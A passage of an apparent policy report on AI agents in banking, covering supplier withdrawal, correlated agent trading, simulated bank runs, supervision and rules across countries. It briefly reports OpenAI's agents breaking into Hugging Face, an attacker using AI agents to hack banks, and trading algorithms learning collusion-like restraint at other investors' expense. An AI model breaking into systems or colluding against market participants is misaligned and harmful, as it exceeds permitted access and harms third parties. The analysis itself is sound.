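Testing the replacement in advance makes the biggest difference, because otherwise employees have to check it when they could be handling disputes. Delay also costs the bank money. US law normally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a disputed debit card payment, after which it must usually credit the customer provisionally to get more time.

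An older model from the same developer is the easiest replacement, but would be useless if the developer failed or an order covered all its models. A model from a second developer protects against both. A bank could also keep an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers, so no supplier can switch it off. The bank would have to maintain the computers, and might have to limit the agent to simpler disputes if the model were less capable.

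Every plan in the table also assumes that the replacement will have enough capacity to serve the bank. If hundreds of companies lose one model on the same day and turn to the same alternative, its developer may run short of computing power and limit how much each customer can use. A bank can pay to reserve capacity in advance, but it cannot learn from its own tests how many other companies are relying on the same spare capacity. Joint exercises with suppliers, which the FSB encouraged in June, could reveal this.

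Designation would not have prevented the withdrawal. European and British overseers can ask a developer how it would manage a sudden loss of service, but they cannot overrule the US government. Banks outside the United States that switch to another American developer may therefore face the same risk.

### Would designating AI developers help or harm?

One objection to designation is that it entrenches large suppliers. Cautious banks may treat a place on the official list as a seal of approval and choose a listed developer over a smaller rival. AI companies' interest in joining the list suggests that some of them expect a commercial benefit, though they may also prefer a single overseer to audits by hundreds of banks.

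The burdens of designation, however, fall on companies that are already large. A designated supplier has to answer the overseer's questions and, in the EU, pay fees for its own oversight, while a new competitor does neither. Authorities can also discourage buyers from treating designation as a seal of approval. The British Treasury wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service, and British rules forbid a designated supplier from suggesting that regulators endorse it, although some buyers will still assume that they do.

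Critics also worry that designation implies state backing. If a government declares a developer critical to the financial system, investors may expect it to rescue the developer, which could then borrow more cheaply and take greater risks. Banks might also spend less on alternatives. But designation doesn't give a developer access to central bank loans or guarantee its debts. A government would be tempted to rescue any developer that most banks needed, designated or not. It would be better able to refuse if an overseer had already required the developer to plan for its own failure.

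A more practical concern is that banks will do less checking themselves. British and European law both leave banks fully responsible for their suppliers, but a manager with a limited budget may reasonably see little reason to audit a company that three regulators already oversee. Regulators could reduce the duplication by sharing some of their findings with banks. But they examine the supplier's service in general, and only the bank can test whether its own agent works on another model.

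On balance, the authorities should designate a developer once many banks depend on its models for important functions. An overseer could obtain information that most banks cannot, and could press for longer notice of changes on behalf of all of them. The objections to designating developers early are stronger, because an official list might then influence which developers banks choose. In the meantime, authorities could ask every bank to name the model behind each important agent and show when it last ran that agent on a different model.

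## Many banks' agents acting alike

When a supplier fails, agents at many banks stop at once, but a bank with a tested alternative can switch to it. Agents can also cause trouble across the financial system when all of them are working as intended. In a hypothetical case, agents at 40 banks manage holdings of government bonds, and each bank has sensibly told its agent to sell some bonds when prices become too volatile. When that happens, all 40 sell, which lowers the price and increases volatility, so the agents sell more. A backup model would not help, because each bank would give it the same instructions.

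Banks take short-term loans from one another and from investment funds. The lenders' AI agents might all respond to the same rumour by refusing to renew their loans to one bank.

Customers' agents could move deposits out of a bank together even without a rumour or panic. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank holds £20 billion of household deposits and customers' agents control a tenth of it. If the agents check rates every hour and move money to whichever bank pays the most interest, £2 billion would leave within an hour of a rival offering the best rate.

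Agents from different suppliers can still act alike if they read the same news, follow similar risk limits or react to the same price. This can also happen without modern AI. *AI Trading* (2026) cites the "quant meltdown" of August 2007, when funds with similar computer-driven strategies cut their positions together and destabilised markets.

### Why more agents do not cancel a shared error

Unrelated mistakes by different agents mostly cancel out, because one agent sells too much while another sells too little, but shared mistakes do not, however many agents there are.

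Suppose each of N agents takes an action, such as selling some amount of a bond, with variance s². The correlation between any two agents' actions is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rs² each:

Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average action:

s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

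As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. With 100 agents, the variance is 0.01s² when r is 0 and 0.505s² when r is 0.5. With 1,000 agents, it falls to 0.001s² when r is 0 but only to 0.5005s² when r is 0.5.

In this invented example, each of 100 agents has daily net sales that average zero, with a standard deviation of £10 million. Dealers can absorb total net sales of £300 million a day before the price drops sharply. The last column assumes that total net sales follow a normal distribution.

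| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average action | Standard deviation of total sales | Days on which sales exceed £300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01s² | £100 million | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.109s² | £330 million | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.505s² | £711 million | 34% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which a bank would hardly notice, turns a rare event into a weekly one.

Using more than one model only partly reduces the risk. If half the agents run on one model and half on another, with a correlation of 0.5 within each half and none between them, the variance falls from 0.505s² to 0.255s². Sales would still exceed £300 million on about 28% of days.

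The formula also treats r as fixed, but correlation tends to rise in a crisis, when falling prices push many firms past their risk limits together. An authority that estimated r from calm months would probably get too low a figure.

### Whether AI could reduce herding

Some evidence suggests that AI would make markets calmer. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with language models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders act in turn. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. The price adjusts after each trade. Traders herd if they follow the crowd regardless of their own signal.

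On average, the four models bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price adjusted more slowly, so following the crowd was sometimes profitable. The models did not herd in either version, and in this one they followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

This was partly because the models reasoned badly, mostly explaining their decisions without considering what other people's trades revealed. In an example from Hansen and Lee (2026), a later presentation of the work, the price was 62 and a model valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal or 83 after a bad one, so the model should have bought in both cases.

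The models herded in 47% of decisions after Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable. A bank would presumably tune a trading agent to make money, so this result may be a better guide to the agents banks would use.

Agents can also act alike without herding in this narrow sense. In the version with slower prices, three of the four models followed their signals every time, so their trades differed when their signals did. If they had all read the same central bank announcement, they would probably all have traded the same way. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make markets' responses more varied. That is plausible where agents have different information, such as their own banks' customer records, but not where they all react to public news.

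Agents running on the same model could also share an odd mistake. When Hansen and Lee used red for good signals and green for bad ones, a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, all made by one model that got every decision wrong. If every agent in a market had run on that model, none would have corrected the price. The newest of the four models did not have this problem, but all four are now old, and Hansen and Lee warn that future models may behave differently.

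*Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language-model traders in asset markets, is less reassuring. It concludes that these traders could make bubbles hard to predict and might increase volatility. So AI may well reduce bubbles caused by people copying one another, but this offers little protection against many agents drawing the same conclusion from the same news.

### Trading algorithms that learn not to compete

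*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studied simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table of how profitable it expects each trade to be in each situation. After a trade, it updates the relevant entry, giving the new result a weight of 1% and the old estimate 99%.

In the main simulations, two of these algorithms are given an asset's true value and trade on it repeatedly, without being able to communicate. If both trade aggressively, the price quickly reflects that information and neither earns much. They earn more, at other investors' expense, if both hold back, but each could then increase its own profit by trading slightly more than the other.

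Dou and colleagues measured the result on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. Over 1,000 sessions, the algorithms' average profits were well above the competitive level, across a wide range of market conditions. They got there in two ways:

- Where prices were informative, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously and to switch to aggressive trading after a sharp price move. The switch worked as a punishment for trading too much.
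- Where random trades dominated prices, an algorithm that lost heavily on an aggressive trade through bad luck rarely tried it again. Both algorithms became too cautious, and both profited from it.

In both cases prices became less informative and the market less liquid, so other investors found it more expensive to trade.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. This is a reasonable objection to the word, and it matters legally because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent. But other investors bear the same cost whether or not the conduct is called collusion.

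That cost is a steady loss for investors but is unlikely to cause a crisis by itself. A second study by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, is more worrying for stability. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that algorithms able to plan ahead learned to buy together, which created a bubble, and then to sell together, which caused a crash-like fall. As in real markets, some investors in the study chase rising prices and others have too little money to correct those prices, according to its abstract.

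### A simulated bank run

In the experiment closest to banking, Fu, Xu and Ren (*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, 2026) gave 15 language-model depositors accounts at one bank. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor stated a probability of withdrawing, and software drew the decisions from these probabilities. The bank paid withdrawals from cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It would have survived if enough depositors had stayed.

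The bank failed in 27 of 35 runs, or 77%, though nobody had told the models to cause trouble. Each withdrawal protected one depositor but weakened the bank for the rest, much as in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a day.

In a similar experiment, eight creditors decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower. The borrower defaulted in 83% of runs. In 26 of the 29 defaults, the creditors caused the borrower to fail before its first assets had matured.

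No model was safe in both settings. With four of the seven models, the bank failed in all five trials. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived every trial, but the borrower in the loan experiment defaulted every time. An authority therefore could not make the system safe just by approving a good model.

Fu and colleagues then let depositors form coalitions, and the software locked in members' money for a time. Bank failures fell to 26%. Paying depositors to stay was less effective. The bank still failed in 46% of runs, partly because the promised payments added to what it owed. Early commitments mattered most, because other depositors could treat the locked-in money as a reason to stay.

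Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, so these failure rates are not forecasts. The bank still failed in most simulations when they made the conditions easier. The same model played every depositor in a simulation, and there was no deposit insurer or central bank. The study had no human depositors for comparison, so it cannot show that agents are more likely than people to run on a bank.

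### How far laboratory markets resemble real ones

Most of these experiments have one asset or one bank and a handful of traders. Real markets mix people, simple programs and several AI models, whose owners have given them different goals. That variety should make real agents act less alike than those in the experiments.

Laboratory markets can also be calmer than real ones because they leave out borrowed money, as the herding experiment does. In a real market, a fund that has borrowed to buy bonds may have to sell when their price falls, whatever its agent would otherwise do, and its sales can force other funds to sell.

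Another difference is learning time. The algorithms in Dou and colleagues' simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. Firms can avoid the wait by training algorithms in simulated markets, as hedge funds already do, but an algorithm trained against simulated rivals may not cooperate with real ones.

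Goldstein argues that experiments on AI are easier to apply to the real world than experiments on people. This is partly true, because a researcher can test the same algorithm that a firm uses, while a student in a laboratory may behave differently from a trader with a job to lose. But researchers rarely have access to the agents that banks use or the instructions banks give them. The experiments are good evidence that sensible agents can produce bad results together, but they are a poor guide to how often this will happen.

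### What the Bank of England and others have concluded

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, published its main analysis of AI, *Financial Stability in Focus*, in April 2025. The committee warned that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. This could happen even if each firm managed its own risks well, because firms may lack the information or the incentive to consider the system as a whole.

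The committee applied the same reasoning to lending. If many banks use models with a common weakness, they may all misjudge the same risk. Normally a small business that one bank wrongly turns down can try another, but if every bank's agent makes the same mistake, the business cannot borrow from any of them. If the agents all underestimate a risk, the banks will all make bad loans.

In 2025, trading models that act on their own did not yet appear to be widely used. The committee planned to follow developments through the Bank's AI survey, talks with firms and information from supervisors. About half the firms in the 2024 survey had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, so they could hardly have told the Bank whether their models resembled other firms'.

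In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI stress tests. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, had told the Treasury Committee that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable, Claims Journal (2026) reports. The MPs also accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened, which Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, denied in April (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the Bank was working with foreign authorities to simulate when trading agents might herd, and that it planned to include AI scenarios in its wider stress testing.

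Breeden was blunter in June, when she told the European Central Bank's annual forum that agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all reacted the same way at once, and that new rules might be necessary (The Next Web, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026).

In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported some early signs from real markets. Exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed ones took over a year. Such fast turnover would let the funds sell alike sooner, though it doesn't prove that they trade alike. The IMF advised authorities and exchanges to review their rules for halting trading and the collateral they require from traders.

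European Central Bank staff warned in May 2024 that herding could increase if many firms used the same few models. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, suggested responses including better trading halts and changes to capital and liquidity requirements.

### Safeguards for markets

Authorities already have several ways to slow trading. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. EU rules require exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and change their agents' instructions. If they change nothing, the agents may start selling again when the market reopens.

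Hansen and Lee consider trading halts better suited to irrational herding than to herding with a good reason. If everyone is selling a bank's shares because the bank is insolvent, a 15-minute halt will not change their reason for selling.

EU rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders. This works well for one faulty program, like Knight Capital's. It is less useful when agents are working as intended, because no single bank has an obvious reason to stop its own. If many banks used their switches at once, they could even do harm, since the market would lose buyers as well as sellers. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, many automated traders paused after prices began to fall, which made the fall worse.

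System-wide stress tests can find a problem before it happens. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock, and examined how their responses would combine. An authority could test agents directly instead of relying on what firms expected to do. It could give 30 banks' agents the same 500 simulated trading days, record what each one sold and calculate r. It could then feed the resulting fall in prices back to the agents and see whether they sold more. It would have to repeat the test whenever banks changed their models or instructions.

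Existing data would help only a little. EU firms' transaction reports identify the algorithm behind a trade by a code that the firm itself assigns, so they would not show that two banks' agents run on the same foundation model.

### Safeguards for deposits and payments

Most of these tools do not reach agents that move deposits or make payments.

| Tool | Agents that trade | Agents that handle deposits and payments |
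|---|---|---|
| Trading halts | Yes, on exchanges | No |
| Kill switches | Yes, one firm at a time | A bank can stop its own agents but not its customers' |
| System-wide stress tests | Yes | Possible, but customers' agents are hard to include |
| Data collection | Reports identify the algorithm | Reports show money leaving but not whether agents moved it |
| Deposit insurance, liquidity rules and central bank loans | Only indirectly | Yes |

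A bank could try to block its customers' agents during a run, but people would probably take this as a sign that the bank could not pay them, and would start withdrawing money themselves.

Deposit insurance removes much of the reason to withdraw money from a weak bank. It covers up to £120,000 per person at each bank in Britain and usually $250,000 in the United States. An agent could get more of a customer's savings covered by spreading them across several banks to keep each balance under the limit. But insurance doesn't stop agents from moving deposits to banks that pay higher interest.

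Liquidity rules help a bank meet withdrawals, whatever the reason for them. The Basel Committee's standard requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last through 30 days of stress. Banks must typically assume that 5% of well-insured household deposits will leave in that period, and 10% of less stable ones. If three quarters of the invented bank's £20 billion were well insured, the assumed outflow would be £1.25 billion over 30 days, whereas its customers' agents moved £2 billion in an hour. The bank would also hold liquid assets against other risks, and could borrow from the central bank if it had arranged collateral in advance, but it would have very little time.

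Payments between banks can also stall if each bank's agent saves cash by waiting for incoming money before it sends any out. CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments, already has a suitable rule, under which banks are expected to send set shares of their payments by certain times of day. The rule applies whether a person or an agent decides when to pay.

The most useful change for deposits would be for supervisors to assume faster withdrawals from accounts that agents control and to require banks to hold more liquid assets against those accounts. Banks would first have to identify them, and customers who have given an agent their password have little reason to tell their bank.

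## How national supervisors examine banks' use of agents

A supervisor doesn't need a new rule to ask a bank which accounts its AI agents control. In most countries, the supervisor can also demand records, question staff and press the bank to change its practices. Supervisors do most of this in private, so outsiders see little of what they do about agents.

### From a question to a penalty

An examination usually begins with an information request. Examiners might ask for the bank's AI inventory, test results and supplier contracts, and use the replies to decide what to examine closely. On site, they interview staff, review samples of an agent's work and check whether people follow the bank's policies. Supervisors keep permanent teams on the largest banks and examine them continuously.

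The examiners then send the bank their findings, which are confidential. In the United States, the main form is the "matter requiring attention", a written criticism that managers must address by a deadline. The European Central Bank and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority send letters that serve much the same purpose.

Supervisors can fine a bank that fails to fix a problem or issue an order against it. American agencies normally publish these orders. In 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined Citigroup about $136 million for being too slow to fix weaknesses in its data and risk management, which they had ordered it to do in 2020.

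A supervisor can also require a bank to hold more capital. In 2023 Australia's supervisor made the health insurer Medibank hold an extra A$250 million after a cyber attack exposed weaknesses in its security. Holding extra capital reduces shareholders' returns until the weakness is fixed, which gives managers a reason to fix it quickly, though the capital itself does not make an agent safer.

Banks can appeal the decisions of OCC examiners, and the agency has had a process for this since at least 1994, according to the Federal Register (2026).

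### One concern about an agent, from question to remedy

Suppose an American bank lets an agent refund disputed card payments of up to $200 each (the figures here are invented). In its reply to the supervisor's information request, the bank says the agent has a kill switch. On site, an examiner asks the night staff to use it. They have to phone the supplier, and the agent stops 50 minutes later.

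The examiner then looks at the agent's limits and finds that it can send 20 refunds a minute. An attacker who controlled it for those 50 minutes could have taken $200,000. The bank's written answer was true but would have given the examiner the wrong impression.

The bank fixes the problem at little cost. It installs a switch that lets its own staff stop the agent, gives the night manager authority to use it, and caps total refunds at $5,000 an hour. Until the switch is ready, the bank lowers the agent's limit to $20. Six months later the examiner returns, watches a drill in which the agent stops within two minutes, and closes the matter.

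All this assumes that the examiner can insist on changes. In the United States, that now depends heavily on how large the possible loss is relative to the bank's capital, and the $200,000 here is less than 0.01%.

### A higher bar for American examiners

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued a rule, effective 2 November, that limits what their examiners may criticise. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) sets out the new definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual legal ground for an order. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have caused material harm, or be likely to materially harm the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk.

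The rule also sets a uniform standard for matters requiring attention. The OCC (2026) said in its announcement that the agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). PwC's *Regulator testimony, prediction markets and resolution reform* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve had already closed or downgraded some of its outstanding findings by June.

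There is a decent case for the change. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. With fewer findings to address, it might have dealt with the risk that caused its failure. When examiners write up every missing form, managers can also come to treat all findings as paperwork.

But the rule creates two difficulties when examiners apply it to agents. The first is that it depends on the size of the possible harm. The refund agent's weak switch could not materially harm a bank with $3 billion of capital, so the examiner could probably offer only an observation, which the bank may ignore, unless the agent had also broken a law. If an agent that pays other banks had the same weak switch, 30 wrong payments of $10 million would cost a tenth of the bank's capital, and the examiner would have a strong case. But banks tend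 to try agents in minor work first and extend them later, as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) noted in its June draft, so the examiner would have to wait until the weakness was dangerous before making more than an observation.

Another difficulty is that nobody has written down the "generally accepted standards" for running an agent. SR 26-2 does not cover agents, and the OCC says its November framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks. An examiner who wants to criticise a bank's use of an agent must therefore show that the bank has departed from standards that the agencies have declined to write. The FSB's voluntary practices may come to serve as those standards, at least for large banks.

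Sixteen state attorneys general, including New York's, opposed the rule when the agencies proposed it, warning in their comment letter of "disastrous consequences for everyday Americans". In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked regulators to scrap the limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, but the agencies have kept them.

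### What examiners asked about in 2026

Most of what is known about this year's examinations comes from anonymous sources. In May the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to deal with weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*). The OCC was also trying out the model itself. Examiners stayed in touch with the banks, so oversight continued during the pause. The pause suggests that an examination can tie up a substantial part of a large bank's security staff.

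By June, AI was coming up in every bank examination, according to one of three unnamed sources in *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Daily Record. Examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk work such as lending and sanctions screening. They also asked whether a bank could shut a system down, who had the authority to do so, and whether a tool could infer information it had no permission to see. For example, a fraud-detection agent that reads only payments could infer from payments to a clinic that a customer is ill.

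In October Anand and colleagues at Reuters, citing six unnamed people, reported that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed models, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The risks of using a Chinese model depend partly on how the bank runs it. A bank that sends customers' data to a model over the internet has to trust whoever runs the model, while a bank that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers keeps the data but still has to worry about hidden flaws.

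The question about cyber defence is awkward for banks because an agent that defends a network needs wide access and has to act fast, and examiners would normally want to restrict both. Attackers are already using agents. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent, along with Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks.

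Reuters reported that American supervisors asked what banks' systems might do, while the Bank of England and the European Central Bank pressed for better plans to recover after something goes wrong. This difference may only reflect which officials and bankers were willing to talk to Reuters.

There is some reason to trust these accounts, because the June and October reports are consistent with each other and the OCC has since published a document that covers many of the same topics. The accounts may still be slanted, since bankers have an interest in making supervision sound burdensome and officials have an interest in making it sound vigilant.

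The November framework has 16 components. Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may record about an agent before using it: its intended and excluded uses, who or what may call on it, which systems it can enter, and when a person has to review or suspend it. An examiner may also look at how the bank handles outside agents that reach it through its website or app, such as those that customers use. The OCC's comments on monitoring cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, so an examiner who followed them would not treat a 99% success rate as sufficient on its own.

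The OCC supervises only some American banks. Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of them. In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State-supervised banks are mostly smaller, tend to buy their agents from suppliers, and have few staff who could have written such questions themselves.

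### National approaches compared

The European Union has gone furthest in imposing binding rules on banks. DORA covers the technology risks of any agent a bank runs. The EU's AI Act adds duties for particular uses. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data and design it so that people can oversee it. Before using one, a bank must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, and it must assign competent people to oversee it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

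The EU AI Act classifies an agent by the job it does. An agent that decides on personal loans would be high-risk, while one that settles card disputes would not. An agent that only collects payslips for a credit model is harder to classify. The Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks from the high-risk category, but not if the system profiles people, as an agent that sorts an applicant's spending into categories probably does.

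Britain has no AI rules specifically for banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice for agents at the end of November 2026, but it would have to base any penalty on an existing rule, such as the duty to act to deliver good outcomes for consumers. A named senior manager is also accountable for a bank's use of agents. The FCA helps firms test AI on real customers through its AI Live Testing programme.

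The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to every financial institution and explicitly cover AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, and match its controls to the rating. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but MAS can consider a bank's failure to follow them when it assesses the bank's risk.

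Hong Kong relies more on supervised trials. Its central bank, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, runs a programme in which banks test generative AI with technical support and feedback from supervisors. In October 2025 it chose 27 projects from 20 banks for the second round. The trials show supervisors how the systems fail before they reach customers, but only at banks that apply. In a 2024 circular on generative AI, the authority asked banks to keep a person involved in decisions during the early stages.

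| | Latest main document | Who it applies to | How firm it is | Agents by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 | Examiners of national banks | Binds no bank | Yes |
| European Union | AI Act duties on credit scoring, from December 2027 | Developers and users of these systems | Law, with fines | No |
| Britain | FCA examples of good and poor practice, November 2026 | Firms the FCA regulates | Illustrates existing binding rules | Yes |
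| Singapore | MAS guidelines, as proposed in November 2025 | All financial institutions | Not law, but affects MAS's assessment | Yes |
| Hong Kong | Testing programme and 2024 circular | Banks that apply; the circular covers all banks | Trials are voluntary; supervisors expect banks to follow the circular | Not in the circular |

Only non-binding documents mention agents, but the general laws that bind banks still apply when a bank uses one. A bank that wrongly refuses a refund, for example, is liable whether a clerk or an agent refused it. Examiners get little help from these laws, however, on questions that arise only with agents, such as how often a bank must retest after a supplier changes the model.

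### Pressure for firmer rules

Twenty-six attorneys general of American states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 23 September, asking them to regulate AI immediately. *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) quotes their warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system". Their main example was OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. They blamed developers for rewarding models in training for reaching a goal, which they said encourages reckless methods.

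*Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) sets out the letter's demands, which are mostly about AI developers. They include federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident responses with public findings, and international cooperation to pace AI's advance. None of the incidents the attorneys general cited in the letter took place at a bank, so it is weak evidence about how banks manage their agents. Its proposals could still help bank supervisors. Independent tests of foundation models would give examiners information that most banks cannot get from their suppliers, and public findings after an incident would let every bank check for the same fault.

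In a June letter to the Treasury, Senator Mark Warner (2026) argued that an agent in financial services should owe a duty of loyalty to the person it acts for, as a fiduciary does. He also asked what the Treasury was doing to get banks timely guidance on overseeing AI from outside suppliers. Under such a duty, an agent that a bank offered customers to manage their savings might have to move idle deposits to a rival that paid more interest.

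In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained in January that the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. In its April reply, the Bank of England denied taking a wait-and-see approach.

The MPs have since got roughly half of what they asked for, even though their committee cannot give regulators orders. The Bank plans to add AI scenarios to its stress tests, and the FCA published its examples a month before the committee's deadline for guidance, but the Treasury has yet to designate a dedicated AI developer.

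Most of the industry prefers advice to rules. Bank trade groups asked in March for voluntary guidance on agents, ABA Banking Journal reported. Some people close to the American examinations told Reuters in June that formal guidance might be out of date soon after agencies issued it. As with SR 26-2, rapid change is a poor reason to leave out basic duties, such as listing the agents that can move money and proving that the bank's own staff can stop them.

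### Whether supervisors can check an agent

Examiners need little expertise to ask a bank to demonstrate an agent's kill switch, but much more to judge whether the bank tested the agent well. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a December 2025 survey of 148 supervisory authorities in which 54% said they lacked the capability to assess AI-based tools and models. Only 2% of the authorities had put generative AI into sustained use in their own work, while 30% of financial institutions in a separate survey said they had fully deployed it.

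The 2% and 30% figures are hard to compare because they come from surveys that asked different organisations about slightly different things. One of the organisations behind the research also runs a platform for supervisory technology, so it has some interest in finding a shortage. Supervisors can also examine banks' agents well without using agents themselves. The 54% figure is more worrying because authorities have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own weakness.

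Staff numbers are part of the problem. Suppose a supervisor has six AI specialists and 40 banks, each with 50 agents. If a proper review takes one specialist two weeks, and each works 44 weeks a year, the team can review 132 agents a year and would need 15 years to review all 2,000. Reviewing only the five agents at each bank that can move money would take 18 months. By then suppliers will have changed many of the models, so examiners would have to rely mainly on the banks' own tests. Some authorities are also shrinking. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

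Supervisors also generally lack the detailed, real-time records that banks have. Fernández and colleagues found that the resulting data problems were the main obstacle to authorities' own use of AI. An examiner who receives quarterly figures on an agent's errors might learn of a ten-day fault two months after it ended.

Better tools could make up for some of this. One central bank uses an agent to pick out high-risk areas at the firms it supervises, which has cut a review from a week to less than a day. A human analyst still decides what to do next. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has a project called Noor to give supervisors methods for examining the inner workings of banks' models. A shared set of test cases, including misleading messages from customers, would be simpler and might be more useful for agents. An examiner could run the tests on any bank's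 agent, but would have to keep some cases secret so that suppliers couldn't train their agents to pass them.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, pointed out another gap in the law. The agency that supervises American credit unions had no authority to examine their technology suppliers. A credit union that rents an agent may know very little about it, and the supervisor cannot examine the supplier to learn more.

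### What confidentiality hides

Supervisors have good reasons to keep findings secret. A bank will speak more frankly to an examiner who cannot repeat what it says, and a published finding that a bank cannot stop its payment agent would attract criminals. News of a serious weakness might also frighten depositors into withdrawing their money.

However, information that banks give supervisors stays secret only if the supervisors' own systems are secure. The OCC disclosed in 2025 that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, and a file listing every agent at a bank and what each can access would be worth stealing. In July, the American agencies issued a joint statement on handling highly sensitive information. According to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026), banks must report a serious breach to their regulators within 36 hours, while the regulators have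 promised, in a memo that nobody can enforce, to tell banks about their own breaches within 72 hours.

Confidentiality also makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to judge whether examinations work. The public learned of the 31 supervisory findings against Silicon Valley Bank only because the Federal Reserve released them after the bank failed. The public record would look the same whether examiners had found dozens of weak kill switches this year or had never tested one.

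As of early December 2026, no banking authority appears to have published an enforcement action over a bank's use of an AI agent. The closest American example is a July 2025 settlement between Massachusetts's attorney general and Earnest, a nonbank student lender. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, partly over an AI model that helped decide loan applications but was not an agent.

The absence of cases is weak evidence that agents are safe, because few agents seem to have had the power to do serious damage and supervisors settle most problems in private. Penalties can also take years. British regulators didn't fine TSB for its failed 2018 migration until 2022, so a case about an agent that failed this summer might not appear until 2030. Supervisors could publish some information much sooner. The Federal Reserve already publishes counts of its outstanding findings by subject, and it could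 add a count for AI agents without naming any bank.

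## Whether bank regulation could be a model for regulating AI more widely

Authorities could extend the rules for banks to other organisations that rely on AI agents, such as hospitals and power companies. They could also supervise AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the way they supervise banks. Extending the rules to a hospital mostly requires finding someone to enforce them. Supervising a developer like a bank is harder, because several of the rules depend on conditions that banks meet but developers don't.

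### Applying the banks' rules to hospitals and power companies

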